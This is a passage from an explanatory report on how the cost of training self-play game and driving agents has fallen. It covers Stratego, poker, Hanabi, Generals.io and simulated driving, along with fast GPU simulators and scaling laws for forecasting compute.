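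*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this run would cost $3–4.5 million at 2025 prices. The estimate relies on one DeepNash author's recollection that the run took two to three months and used third-generation TPUs. It works out at about $2 per node-hour. As with AlphaStar, the cost depends on whether a node was one chip or a board of four. If $2 was the hourly price of one chip and each node had four, the run would cost $12–18 million.

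### How Ataraxos learns

Sokota and colleagues built their own Stratego program, Ataraxos, for less than $8,000. It trained on 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre GPUs) for a week, and another network then trained on four of them for four days. The total was 3,072 GPU-hours, at no more than $2.60 each.

Ataraxos learns the two phases of the game separately, with one network placing the 40 pieces and another choosing the moves. Both are small transformers, with 12.6 and 14.7 million parameters. In each training cycle, the 16 GPUs play about five million moves, drawing each one directly from the move network's probabilities. Sokota and colleagues also tried using search to generate the games, but the benefit didn't make up for the slower play.

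The program then estimates each move's advantage, meaning how much better or worse the move turned out than expected. It keeps at most a quarter of the moves, those with the largest positive or negative advantages, and uses them to update the move network by policy gradient. One penalty limits how far the new strategy can move from the one that played the games. Another pulls it towards a fixed reference strategy, which picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it.

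The main idea is to reduce the second penalty and the size of the updates together. In training cycle n, the penalty's weight is 0.05 ÷ n^0.3. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is 0.5 ÷ n^1.1, kept between 0.000005 and 0.0001. Over the run's roughly 42,000 training cycles, the penalty's weight falls by a factor of about 24 and the learning rate by a factor of 20. Early on, when the program plays badly, it can make large updates because a strong penalty keeps them from making its strategy cycle. Later it needs a weak penalty, since a strong one would hold it too close to random play, and small updates keep the learning stable. DeepNash instead kept the penalty's weight and the learning rate fixed and moved the reference.

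The penalty has to shrink at about the right rate. When Sokota and colleagues reduced it too slowly, the program stayed weak. When they reduced it too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play became predictable and it then had trouble learning more.

After this training, a third network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from everything the player has seen. Sokota and colleagues call it the belief network. It makes search possible during matches:

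1. The belief network proposes possible arrangements of the hidden pieces.
2. For each legal move, the program plays out continuations from those arrangements, with the move network playing both sides. It runs about 1,000 continuations in all, each 40 moves long.
3. The move network estimates who is winning at the end of each continuation, and the program averages these estimates into a value q for each legal move.
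4. The program adjusts the move network's probabilities and draws its move from the result.

The adjustment in the last step is one more learning update, applied only to the current position:

new probability ∝ (e^q × ρ^0.002 × π^0.02)^(1 ÷ 0.022),

where π is the move network's probability for the move and ρ is the random reference strategy's. If two moves start out equally likely under both, and one has a value 0.022 higher, it becomes 2.7 times as likely. On a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, that difference is worth about one percentage point in winning chances. The search can therefore change the program's play a good deal while still leaving it unpredictable.

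### What each part contributed

The ratings below show how the search performed with different settings. Ratings for the versions with search have margins of error of roughly 15 to 50 Elo.

| Version | Elo | GPU-seconds per move |
|---|---|---|
| Move network alone | 2,095 | 0.004 |
| Search used in the match | 2,218 | 1.26 |
| 200 continuations of 10 moves | 2,169 | 0.26 |
| Hidden pieces guessed as if the opponent had played at random | 2,148 | 1.07 |
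| No penalty for departing from the move network | 1,733 | 1.26 |

Search added about 120 Elo, and a version that used much less compute added more than half of that. Without the penalty for departing from the move network, search made the program far weaker than it was with no search. The values q are calculated as if the opponent plays like the move network, so search without the penalty exploits quirks of that network that other opponents don't share.

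Discarding the low-advantage moves cut the time per training cycle by a factor of about 2.5. It also made the program learn more from each game and reach a higher final strength, an effect that Sokota and colleagues say deserves further study. Doing the arithmetic in a shorter 16-bit format made cycles about three times as fast with no loss of strength. Across three repeated runs, the program did worse when the falling learning rate, the falling penalty, or the discarding of moves was removed. Sokota and colleagues didn't retune the other settings after removing each part, so these tests may exaggerate how much a program designed without that part would lose.

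### The match against Niemeijer

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, drew four and lost one. The games were spread over three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

DeepNash's results were weaker. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and came third in the site's all-time ranking. But most strong players had left Gravon by then, according to Sokota and colleagues, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 games and lost nine, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked people it played, including Niemeijer.

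### Splitting up the 500-fold saving

Sokota and colleagues put the cost of Ataraxos's main training run at about a 500th of DeepNash's. They also report that the run used about a 30th of the games and a 100th of the training examples. These two figures overlap, because a run with fewer games has fewer positions to train on. Multiplying them as if they were separate savings would give a factor of 3,000, six times the whole saving.

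| | DeepNash | Ataraxos | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | $8,000 | 375–560 |
| Games | 5.5 billion | 163 million | 34 |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | About 50 billion | 100–200 |
| Examples per game | 900–1,800 | About 310 | 3–6 |
| Games per dollar | 1,200–1,800 | 20,000 | 11–17 |
| Examples per dollar | 1.1–3.3 million | 6.3 million | 2–6 |

The saving can be broken down by game or by training example. Ataraxos played 34 times fewer games, and each game cost 11 to 17 times less. It trained on 100 to 200 times fewer examples, and each example cost two to six times less. Both breakdowns describe the same total saving, so a forecast should use only one.

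The second split leaves only a small saving for faster code and better chips to explain. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so at $2.60 an hour a dollar buys 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at full speed. At $2 an hour, a third-generation TPU board gives 7.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar and a single chip gives 1.9 × 10¹⁷. Better chips alone therefore account for a factor of between 1.8 and 7, depending on whether a node was a board or a single chip, which is about as large as the whole saving per example.

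The engineering still helped. Ataraxos ran its simulator on the GPUs, which would otherwise have been idle much of the time. But it had to play about four moves for every one it trained on, which increased the compute needed for each example. Discarding moves affected several rows of the table, since it reduced the number of examples, sped up each cycle and helped the program learn from fewer games.

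The run used about 10% of the arithmetic its 16 GPUs could have done at peak speed, which leaves room for further savings on the same hardware. The move network processes 93 inputs, one for each usable square and one for predicting the result, so an evaluation takes about 2 × 14.7 million × 93 = 2.7 × 10⁹ FLOP. The run played 208 billion moves, which took 5.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training on 50 billion examples, each needing three times the arithmetic of an evaluation, took another 4.1 × 10²⁰. The total is about 10²¹ FLOP, or 11 petaflop/s-days. Playing took only 1.4 times as much arithmetic as learning, compared with about 360 times for AlphaGo Zero.

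### Would the saving be larger at equal strength?

The method used for Go and chess would count Ataraxos's training only up to the point when it reached DeepNash's level. Nobody knows when that happened, because the two programs never played each other. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match and offered to build whatever it required, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

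Ataraxos was very probably stronger than DeepNash by the end, so the saving at equal strength should be larger than the ratio of their costs. If Ataraxos's network passed DeepNash halfway through the week, for example, the saving would be about twice as large. It might also have passed DeepNash without search, in which case the cost of the belief network, about an eighth of the total, would be excluded too.

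The other uncertainties are smaller, apart from the size of a TPU node. If DeepNash trained for two months instead of three, its estimated cost falls by a third. Both cost estimates cover only the final run, so they leave out the experiments used to choose Ataraxos's schedules. Both also use 2025 prices, so the ratio includes the advantage of renting a newer chip but not the fall in older chips' prices since 2022. A forecast that applies the full 500-fold saving and then adds a hardware trend for the same three years would count part of the hardware improvement twice.

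Even so, the saving is far larger than the roughly threefold fall that Moore's law predicts between April 2022 and May 2025. Most of it came from learning with less data. But this comparison covers only one pair of programs, and DeepNash was the first attempt at Stratego on this scale, so it probably left many easy savings.

### Poker

Libratus and its successor Pluribus learned by a different kind of self-play, called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays a hand against itself, then works out, for each decision one player made, how much more or less the other actions would have earned. It adds these differences to a running total for each action, called the regret, and chooses actions with high regret more often in later hands. In two-player poker, the average of the strategies it has used approaches a Nash equilibrium.

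No-limit hold'em has far too many situations for this, so both programs treated similar hands and bet sizes as identical during training. This produced a rough strategy for the whole game, which the programs refined by searching during play.

| | Libratus (2017) | Pluribus (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Two-player no-limit hold'em | Six-player no-limit hold'em |
| Training | About 15 million core-hours | 12,400 core-hours |
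| Cost at $0.0116 per core-hour | About $174,000 | $144 |
| Processor cores during play | 1,400 | 28 |
| Winnings against professionals, in big blinds per 1,000 hands | 147 | 48 |

The $144 for Pluribus is Brown and Sandholm's own figure, based on the price of cloud machines that the provider can take back. The table applies the same rate to Libratus. Estimates of Libratus's core-hours vary with what is counted. *Life Isn't Chess—Times Six*, from PSC, the Pittsburgh supercomputing centre whose machine Libratus used, gives 15 million for developing its strategy, as does Carnegie Mellon University. An earlier PSC article gives 19 million. Communications of the ACM reports about 25 million, including the computing done during the match and overnight, when Libratus filled gaps that its opponents had found. Counting training alone, Libratus used about 1,200 times as many core-hours as Pluribus.

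Almost none of the savings between Libratus and Pluribus came from cheaper chips, because the ratio compares core-hours and the programs are only two years apart. Pluribus gave less weight to the hands it played early in training, when it played worst, so it recovered from them faster. In 95% of training rounds, it also skipped actions that looked hopeless, though Libratus already used a version of this technique.

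Pluribus's search changed more. Libratus searched to the end of the hand, which takes too much computing with six players. Pluribus looked only a few moves ahead and then let every player choose among four ways of continuing: the original plan, or versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. An unbalanced plan, like always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, did badly because the opponents could switch to a continuation that punished it. Facebook AI says the earlier techniques could not have handled six players even with 10,000 times as much computing.

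The programs played different games, so the factor of 1,200 doesn't measure a saving at equal strength. Six-player poker is a much larger game, which suggests the true saving is bigger. But Pluribus won by a smaller margin, as Scientific American's *Humans Fold* notes, and its result has a standard error of 25 big blinds per 1,000 hands. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy also no longer guarantees against losing, so Brown and Sandholm aimed only to beat strong humans in practice.

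Libratus may also have trained for longer than it needed to. Brown (2018) reports that the plan it learned in training, played without search, lost to the previous best poker program by 8 big blinds per 1,000 hands, with a margin of error of 15. The version with full search won by 63. Much of Libratus's strength therefore came from search during play, and a plan trained with less compute might have been enough.

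A forecaster who measures from the program that used the most compute in a series will also overestimate how fast compute use falls. Libratus's predecessor, Claudico, used only 2 to 3 million core-hours, according to TOP500, a website that covers supercomputing. Compute use fell 160- to 240-fold from Claudico to Pluribus, compared with 1,200-fold from Libratus to Pluribus.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another limited hints. Sokota and colleagues trained a version of Ataraxos for it on a single L40, a cheaper Nvidia GPU, for two days, plus one day for the belief network. In the two-player game, with both players searching, the program averaged 24.65 points out of 25 and scored 25 in 77.5% of games. Without search, it averaged 24.45 and scored 25 in 69.6% of games.

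Hanabi scores can't go above 25, so a small difference in average score can reflect a large difference in skill. The share of perfect games is a more sensitive test of whether two agents are equally strong. Hanabi is also cooperative, so an agent doesn't need to bluff or avoid being exploited, and three GPU-days of training is a poor guide to the compute a competitive game would need. The Hanabi result does show that the training method and the search work outside Stratego. The networks were copied from an earlier Hanabi program, so their design can't explain any improvement over that program.

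## Making the game itself run faster

In June 2018, OpenAI Five used 128,000 CPU cores to run Dota 2 for only 256 GPUs, or 500 cores per GPU. According to OpenAI (2018), Dota 2 takes milliseconds to compute each frame, while chess or Go takes nanoseconds per step. The system played 180 years of Dota 2 a day, which works out to only about four of the agent's decision steps per second on each core.

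In the simplest arrangement, CPUs and GPUs take turns. The CPUs advance the games and send the new positions to the GPUs, then sit idle while the network chooses actions. The GPUs then wait for the next positions. Running both at once avoids some of this waiting, but the network may have changed by the time the learner receives a position. Berner and colleagues found that learning slowed significantly when the data was about eight parameter versions old, a delay of a few minutes. They therefore sent play to the learner in segments of 34 seconds of game time. They also ran the games at half speed, because each machine could then run slightly more than twice as many.

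### Moving the game onto the GPU

A GPU is fast when it does the same operation on many numbers at once. A simulator written for it stores thousands of games side by side in large arrays and expresses the rules as operations on whole arrays. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The simulator works out what every player in every game can see.
2. The network chooses all the players' actions in one batch.
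3. The simulator applies the actions, advances every game by one step and restarts finished games.
4. After a few hundred steps, the trainer updates the network from the stored play.

The data stay in the GPU's memory, so no chip waits for another. The whole cycle can also run as a single compiled program. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) describes an early version in which the game and the network both ran on the GPU, but an ordinary Python loop called them in turn. Compiling that loop too made small tests about ten times faster.

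### The Generals.io agent

In the online strategy game Generals.io, two players grow armies on a grid and try to capture each other's base, called the general. Players see only their own territory and the squares next to it. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) presents a rewrite of the game for GPUs and compares its speed with that of an earlier simulator. One frame is one game advanced by one turn.

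| Simulator | Hardware | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 64 CPU threads | 8,800 |
| New version | The same 64 CPU threads | 684,000 |
| New version, one game | One H200 GPU | 16,000 |
| New version, 262,144 games at once | One H200 GPU | 42.8 million |

The new code runs about 78 times faster on the same CPUs, and moving it to a GPU makes it another 63 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 4,900 times. Straka reports a speedup of 10,000 times, relative to an older measurement of 3,500 frames per second. To check that the fast version followed the real rules, Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games in it, and every square matched the official game on every turn.

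The agent is a transformer with 15 million parameters. It started from random play and played only against the current version of itself, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. A random player almost never finds a distant general, so training began with the generals 2 to 6 squares apart and increased the distance to normal in five stages.

The final run took seven days on four H200s, or 672 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, it cost about $2,000. The run used roughly 40 billion frames of play and, as estimated from the size of the network, about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 3 petaflop/s-days.

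Straka and colleagues then entered the agent on the game's public ladder for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189 to 67 and 32 to 18. The second result is weaker evidence that the agent is stronger, since a player of equal strength would do that well about 3% of the time. The agent has since dropped to second, after other people built on the published code.

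An earlier agent by Straka and Schmid had reached the top 25 after learning from 16,320 human games. It also relied on extra rewards for territory and armies, and on a pool of past opponents. The new agent needed none of these aids, but it learned from more than 500 times as much self-play.

### What the ablations found

Training on fewer positions saved the most time. Like Ataraxos, the agent learned only from the quarter of moves with the largest positive or negative advantages. On one GPU, a training iteration of 262,144 frames took about 9 seconds with this filter and 20 without it. Those times imply that playing takes about 5 seconds and learning from every position takes about 15. The filter shortens only the learning, so discarding three quarters of the positions roughly halves the total.

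Straka and colleagues tested the filter in 20 one-day runs, five for each of four settings. On average, the filtered runs finished 150 to 250 Elo ahead of the unfiltered ones. After equal numbers of frames, filtered and unfiltered runs were about equally strong, so the gain came from fitting more iterations into the day. The least reliable setting kept only a quarter of the positions, and one of its five runs finished weaker than every unfiltered run.

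Three other tests changed different parts of the method:

- Averaging the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand iterations made the agent 32 Elo stronger near the end of training, at almost no cost.
- Extra rewards for land and armies gave a lead of about 150 Elo after 24 hours, which fell to about 90 after 48. The final agent did without them, but a shorter run might benefit.
- Three different schedules for reducing the learning rate and the bonus for varied play gave similar strength. Each had only one run, so this is weak evidence that the exact schedule doesn't matter.

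The final run used 672 of the 3,550 GPU-hours the paper lists, so the price of that run covers less than a fifth of the reported computing.

### 1.6 billion kilometres of driving

The same approach works for driving in simulation. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving agent in Gigaflow, a simulator that ran 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each. One network of six million parameters controlled all the cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. These road users had different goals and driving styles, and all of them supplied training data.

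The agent drove 1.6 billion km in simulation, equal to 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight A100 GPUs. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report a cost of under $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 for the run. That is about a hundredth of a cent per hour of driving, compared with nearly two cents per hour of play for OpenAI Five. The simulator accounts for only part of this difference, because OpenAI Five's network was also more than 25 times larger.

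The agent, trained without human driving data, beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks. In Gigaflow, it averaged over 3 million km between incidents, though all the other road users were copies of the agent with settings that favoured safety.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's result in an open simulator, PufferDrive, with a modified training process, but it did not reach Gigaflow's performance. Speed was probably not the main obstacle, since Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *PufferDrive 2.0* training at 300,000 steps per second on one GPU, while Gigaflow averaged about 150,000 per GPU.

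### How fast general simulators are now

PufferDrive builds on PufferLib, an open-source library of fast games and training code. PufferLib's own games are short C programs that run on CPUs and exceed a million steps per second on a single core. While the network chooses actions for one batch of games, the CPU advances another. PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0* reports training at up to 4 million steps per second on one RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, for arcade games and networks of about 150,000 parameters. With a harder game and two to three million parameters, training slows to between 500,000 and a million steps per second.

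Complicated physics slows a simulator far more. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026) describes a GPU simulator for surgical robots that runs 2.03 million steps per second when the task is balancing a pole on a cart, but only 8,860 when a robot pushes a soft object. In most of the more demanding tasks, training ran at nearly the same speed as simulation alone, so simulation still took most of the time.

Writing a fast simulator used to take months of specialised work, but coding agents can now do much of it. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) had an AI model rewrite existing games and test each part against the original. They also checked that agents trained in one version performed equally well in the other. Training on Pokemon Showdown, a battle simulator with over 100,000 lines of code, went from 681 steps per second to 15.2 million. A Game Boy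 emulator gained only a factor of 1.5, because it has to reproduce the console's hardware step by step.

### The limit on the gain

If simulation takes a share f of the training time and becomes s times faster, training as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s).

Suppose a run takes 100 hours, 80 for simulation and 20 for the network. A simulator that is 1,000 times faster cuts the 80 hours to about five minutes, but the network still takes 20 hours. The run now takes 20.08 hours, so training is 4.98 times faster. Even an instant simulator would make training only five times faster.

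Karten and colleagues put simulation's usual share of training time at 50–90%, which gives the following range:

| Share of time spent on simulation | Training speedup, simulator 10 times faster | Training speedup, simulator 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 5.0× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.9× |

Most of the time saved by making a game run faster comes from the first tenfold speedup. For the rewrite to make training on Pokemon Showdown 22,000 times faster, the parts it sped up must have taken more than 99.99% of the original training time.

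The Generals.io run shows the same limit. Each iteration played about a million frames and took 16 seconds on four GPUs. The old simulator would have needed about two minutes to produce those frames on a machine with 64 CPU threads. A simulator 4,900 times faster therefore made training only about eight times faster than it would have been with one such machine. Eight of these machines could have roughly kept up with the GPUs, at extra cost.

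The money saved by a faster game depends on simulation's share of the cost, not its share of the time. The CPUs that ran Dota 2 took about 30% of OpenAI Five's budget, so running the game at no cost would have cut the total by a factor of only 1.4, plus any savings from less GPU idle time. A faster game would save almost nothing in Go and chess, where engineering gains like Braun's come from the search instead.

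Speeding up the game also saves less when the network is larger. With a 200-million-parameter network, the single-player games that Karten and colleagues rewrote took at most 4% of training time, so speeding them up further would save almost nothing.

### Where a rewrite doesn't help

Commercial games are hard to rewrite because outsiders usually don't have the source code. Dota 2's rules fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and in 2018 the rules changed about every two weeks, so a copy would also need constant updating. Karten and colleagues built a fast version of a Pokemon card game from rules published on the web, but this is much harder for a game whose exact timings and movements are not written down anywhere. An agent trained on an inexact copy may learn tactics that fail in the real game.

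Physical systems can't run faster than real time, and real roads are too dangerous for learning by trial and error. A simulator can replace them only if it is accurate enough. Gigaflow gave its agent the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles instead of camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues expect that realistic images would substantially increase the compute per step. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained an agent on images by replacing reinforcement learning with a form of imitation that needs less experience.

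Agents that train only with one another may also fail to learn to work with people. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play drivers can behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans. Human data can help, but a faster simulator doesn't make it cheaper to collect. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), adding 30 minutes of human driving to self-play on 100 maps cut the at-fault collision rate in simulated traffic from 28.9% to 16.8%. Self-play on 1,000 maps without human data lowered the rate to 5.8%, but simulated traffic is only a partial test of driving among people.

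Testing against people is slow too. The Generals.io agent played 40 billion frames in a week of training, but its 1,147 rated games took two months on two accounts.

### Is this algorithmic progress?

A faster simulator belongs under utilisation and the compute used to run the game. It doesn't count as algorithmic progress, because the number of games and network evaluations stays the same. It isn't hardware progress either, since the Generals.io rewrite was 78 times faster on the same CPUs. The filter does count as algorithmic progress, because it reduced the arithmetic for each frame without a measurable loss of strength.

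A faster simulator arguably counts as partly an algorithmic improvement, because it changes which methods are practical. The Generals.io agent could do without human games only because it could play so many of its own. But it needed much more self-play than its predecessor, so this example shows that faster simulation can replace human data, not that it reduces the compute needed.

Forecasters should count this saving once for each game rather than as an annual rate, because once simulation has fallen from 80% of training time to 1%, speeding it up further can't produce another fivefold gain. Developers can make the same saving on a new game with a slow simulator, and coding agents make it likely that they will do so early. If the forecast's starting figure already includes the saving, as Ataraxos's $8,000 does, forecasters should not count it again.

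## Estimating the cost of a stronger agent or a harder task

All the savings measured so far are for levels of play that some program had already reached. For a task that nobody has mastered, there is no earlier run to compare with. For example, the fall in the cost of training a Stratego agent from millions of dollars to $8,000 would not have helped anyone predict the original cost of DeepNash.

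Pricing a new task takes a scaling law, a formula fitted to many small training runs that relates compute to strength. For games the usual form is

Elo = s × log₁₀(training compute) + constant,

where s is the Elo gained from each tenfold increase in compute. Getting D points stronger then multiplies the compute by 10^(D ÷ s).

### Hex, from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. A larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-type agents on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, varying the size of the network and the length of training. Jones then rated 2,800 snapshots of these agents on a scale where perfect play scores zero and weaker play scores below zero.

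Between random and perfect play, the best rating at each amount of compute follows

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(FLOP) − 430 × board width − 4,400.

Gaining 510 Elo on the same board therefore takes ten times the compute. Adding one row and one column lowers performance by 430 Elo, and recovering that loss takes 10^(430 ÷ 510), or 7 times the compute. The compute needed to improve on random play at all grows more slowly. Jones reports that it rises fourfold with each added row and column, although the printed coefficients imply only a doubling.

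An agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. (The fitted slope gives 154 Elo per doubling, or a 71% win rate.) The two-thirds figure also arises in a toy game where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. Perhaps a Hex agent similarly has a pool of strategies that grows with its compute, but Jones treats the agreement as a coincidence until it is found in other games.

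To extrapolate to a 13 × 13 board, set Elo to zero and solve for the compute:

log₁₀(FLOP) = (430 × 13 + 4,400) ÷ 510 = 19.6, or 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

An agent 510 Elo short of perfect would need a tenth of that. Jones also rated the same agents in a second way, using only their games against one top agent. That gave noisier ratings and a fit with coefficients of 600, −590 and −4,700. The two fits disagree more the further they go beyond the data:

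| Board | Compute for perfect play, main fit (FLOP) | Second fit (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 (largest tested) | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 3 |
| 11 × 11 | 8.0 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 6 |
| 13 × 13 | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 11 |
| 19 × 19 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 74 |

Training an agent to near-perfect play on a 9 × 9 board took just under three hours on one consumer GPU. If training time is proportional to compute, a 13 × 13 board would take about 7,000 GPU-hours by the main fit and 26,000 by the second. Training all 200 agents used for the forecast took about 500 GPU-hours, much less than either estimate. Fits to the smaller boards predicted results on the larger ones, with an error that shrank as more boards were included, but this was tested only up to 9 × 9.

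### Training more or searching more

These agents searched 64 positions per move. Jones varied that number on the 9 × 9 board and found that with each tenfold increase in training compute, an agent could keep the same rating while searching about a fifteenth as many positions, down to one per move.

An agent of a given strength therefore has no single training cost, and the cheapest split between training and play depends on how many games it will play. Suppose an agent costs $10,000 to train and 10 cents in computing for each game it plays. At the Hex exchange rate, spending another $90,000 on training cuts the cost per game to 0.7 cents, which pays off after about 960,000 games. Spending only $1,000 on training raises the cost per game to $1.50, but is cheaper overall if the agent will play fewer than about 6,400 games.

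An unequal search budget can also distort a comparison. In its chess match, AlphaZero searched about 50 times as many positions per move as Braun's $43 program did in its rating games. At the Hex exchange rate, that is equivalent to about 28 times as much training. The rate for chess may be quite different, especially because the Hex searches went no higher than 512 positions.

### Other games have other slopes

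Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players rotate a quarter of the board after placing each piece and win by lining up five. They express strength as 10^(Elo ÷ 400), so a straight line of Elo against the logarithm of compute becomes a power law. In both games, strength grew as compute to the power 0.55, and each tenfold increase in compute added 220 Elo, less than half the gain in Hex.

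| Gain in strength | Extra compute in Hex | Extra compute in Connect Four and Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| 200 Elo | 2.5× | 8× |
| 400 Elo | 6× | 66× |

At this slope, an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins only 59% of the time, so the two-thirds rule doesn't hold for board games in general. Neumann and Gros don't know why their slope differs from Jones's. They studied different games, and they only widened their networks, while Jones made networks both deeper and wider. They also left most training settings at their defaults, and they warn that tuning could change the exponents. A forecaster who uses a slope from the wrong game could misestimate the compute needed for a 400-point gain by a factor of ten.

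The best network size also grew with the budget, in proportion to compute to the power 0.62. With ten times the compute, the network should be about 4.2 times larger and get 2.4 times as much training. Getting the strongest agent from a fixed budget means ending training long before the agent stops improving. By this scaling rule, the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to 100 times too small for the compute DeepMind spent on them. The rule may not apply to them, because they used a different type of network and learned much larger games. A small network also runs faster in a match, which matters when the time for each move is limited.

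### Where the power laws break

In Connect Four, ratings level off as agents approach perfect play, but a scaling law can also fail well before that point. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that in checkers and the African board game Oware, ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware agents trained with other settings became stronger, so perfect play was not the limit.

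They trace the reversal to the way these games end. Because players keep removing pieces, many games finish in the same few nearly empty positions, which become some of the most common in the training data. The largest Oware network's predictions for opening positions improved at first and then lost some of that gain, while its predictions for endings kept improving. The better ending predictions didn't make up for the loss, because even a weak search can solve a nearly empty board. The explanation is less certain for checkers, where the effect on the data is harder to see.

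Go and chess games don't converge on a few endings in this way, so they may not have this problem, but Neumann and Gros did not train agents on either game. A law fitted to the smaller Oware networks would not have predicted that larger ones would be worse.

### Network size, time horizon and slow games

Many video games have no opponent and therefore no natural Elo rating. The average score is a poor substitute because it can jump when the agent learns one easy skill and then stall. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, used compute itself as the scale. They define an agent's "intrinsic performance", I, as the least compute with which a network of any size in the same family reaches its score. Across several simple video games, a digit-recognition task and one-against-one Dota 2, they found that

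I^(−β) = (N_c ÷ N)^α + (E_c ÷ E)^γ,

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of steps of play, and the other symbols are constants fitted for each task. If the network is too small, the first term dominates and more play hardly helps. If there is too little play, a larger network hardly helps. The best network size grew as compute to a power between 0.4 and 0.8, with 0.76 for Dota 2, but Hilton and colleagues advise against relying on the exact values.

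The amount of play needed also depends on the time horizon, roughly how long an action takes to show its effect. If a reward could be due to any of the last h actions, most of the credit goes to actions that had nothing to do with it. The resulting noise grows in proportion to h, and so does the play needed to average it out. The total play needed is therefore a + b × h, where a and b are constants. If a is 1 million steps and b is 100,000, for example, a horizon of 10 actions needs 2 million steps and a horizon of 1,000 needs 101 million. Hilton and colleagues confirmed the pattern by lengthening the horizon of the digit task. They also found that a network of a given size should train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on the digit task with the shortest horizon.

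When the game itself takes a lot of compute to run, the total compute is proportional to (N + N_e) × E, where N_e is the size of a network that takes as much compute to run as the game. If N_e is a million parameters, enlarging the agent from 100,000 parameters to a million raises the compute per step by only a factor of 1.8. It is usually wasteful to train a network that takes much less compute to run than its game.

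Forecasters can't use intrinsic performance to estimate the compute needed for a level of play that no agent has reached, because its definition relies on runs that did reach that level. They need a measure such as Elo, which keeps rising smoothly as agents improve.

### How well a forecast holds up

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) adapts Elo ratings to two single-player games, the space shooter StarPilot and the survival game Craftax. Two agents play the same set of levels, and the one with the higher score on a level wins it. This is not self-play, but the study is one of the few that predicted the result of a larger experiment and then ran it.

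The laws were fitted to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the predicted ratings were within 45 Elo of the best achieved. At 10¹⁹, both agents were about 80 Elo weaker than predicted. The slopes were 241 and 224 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, so making up 80 Elo would take a little over twice as much. The same method extrapolated much less accurately when applied to average scores. The larger Craftax run scored 54.0%, against a previous best of 20.6%, but used 34 times as much play.

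The best network size did not always grow with compute. In Craftax, a larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and won again at 10¹⁵. Around the middle budget, the agents stopped fighting enemies so they could enter a dungeon. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the smaller network won there because replacing one skill with another needs no extra capacity, and a smaller network sees more play for the same compute. They doubt that one law can cover every game.

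### From small games to StarCraft

OpenAI Five's updates used 6,700 times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and AlphaStar perhaps 20,000 times as much. None of these studies trained a series of agents on StarCraft II or five-against-five Dota 2. StarCraft has no equivalent of Hex's board width, since a smaller map or fewer unit types would change which strategies work. Elo is also less reliable in such games, because it assumes that if player A beats player B, A will tend to beat anyone B beats. That assumption fails when strategies form cycles, which is the problem that led AlphaStar's developers to use a league.

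Each scaling law also describes only one algorithm. A better algorithm may raise the constant, which cuts compute by the same factor at every strength, or raise the slope, which cuts it by a larger factor at higher strengths. Suppose the slope rises from 400 to 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, with no change at the bottom of the scale. An agent 400 Elo above the bottom then needs 1.6 times less compute, and one 1,200 Elo above it needs 4 times less. A saving measured at AlphaZero's level may therefore be too low or too high for a much stronger agent.

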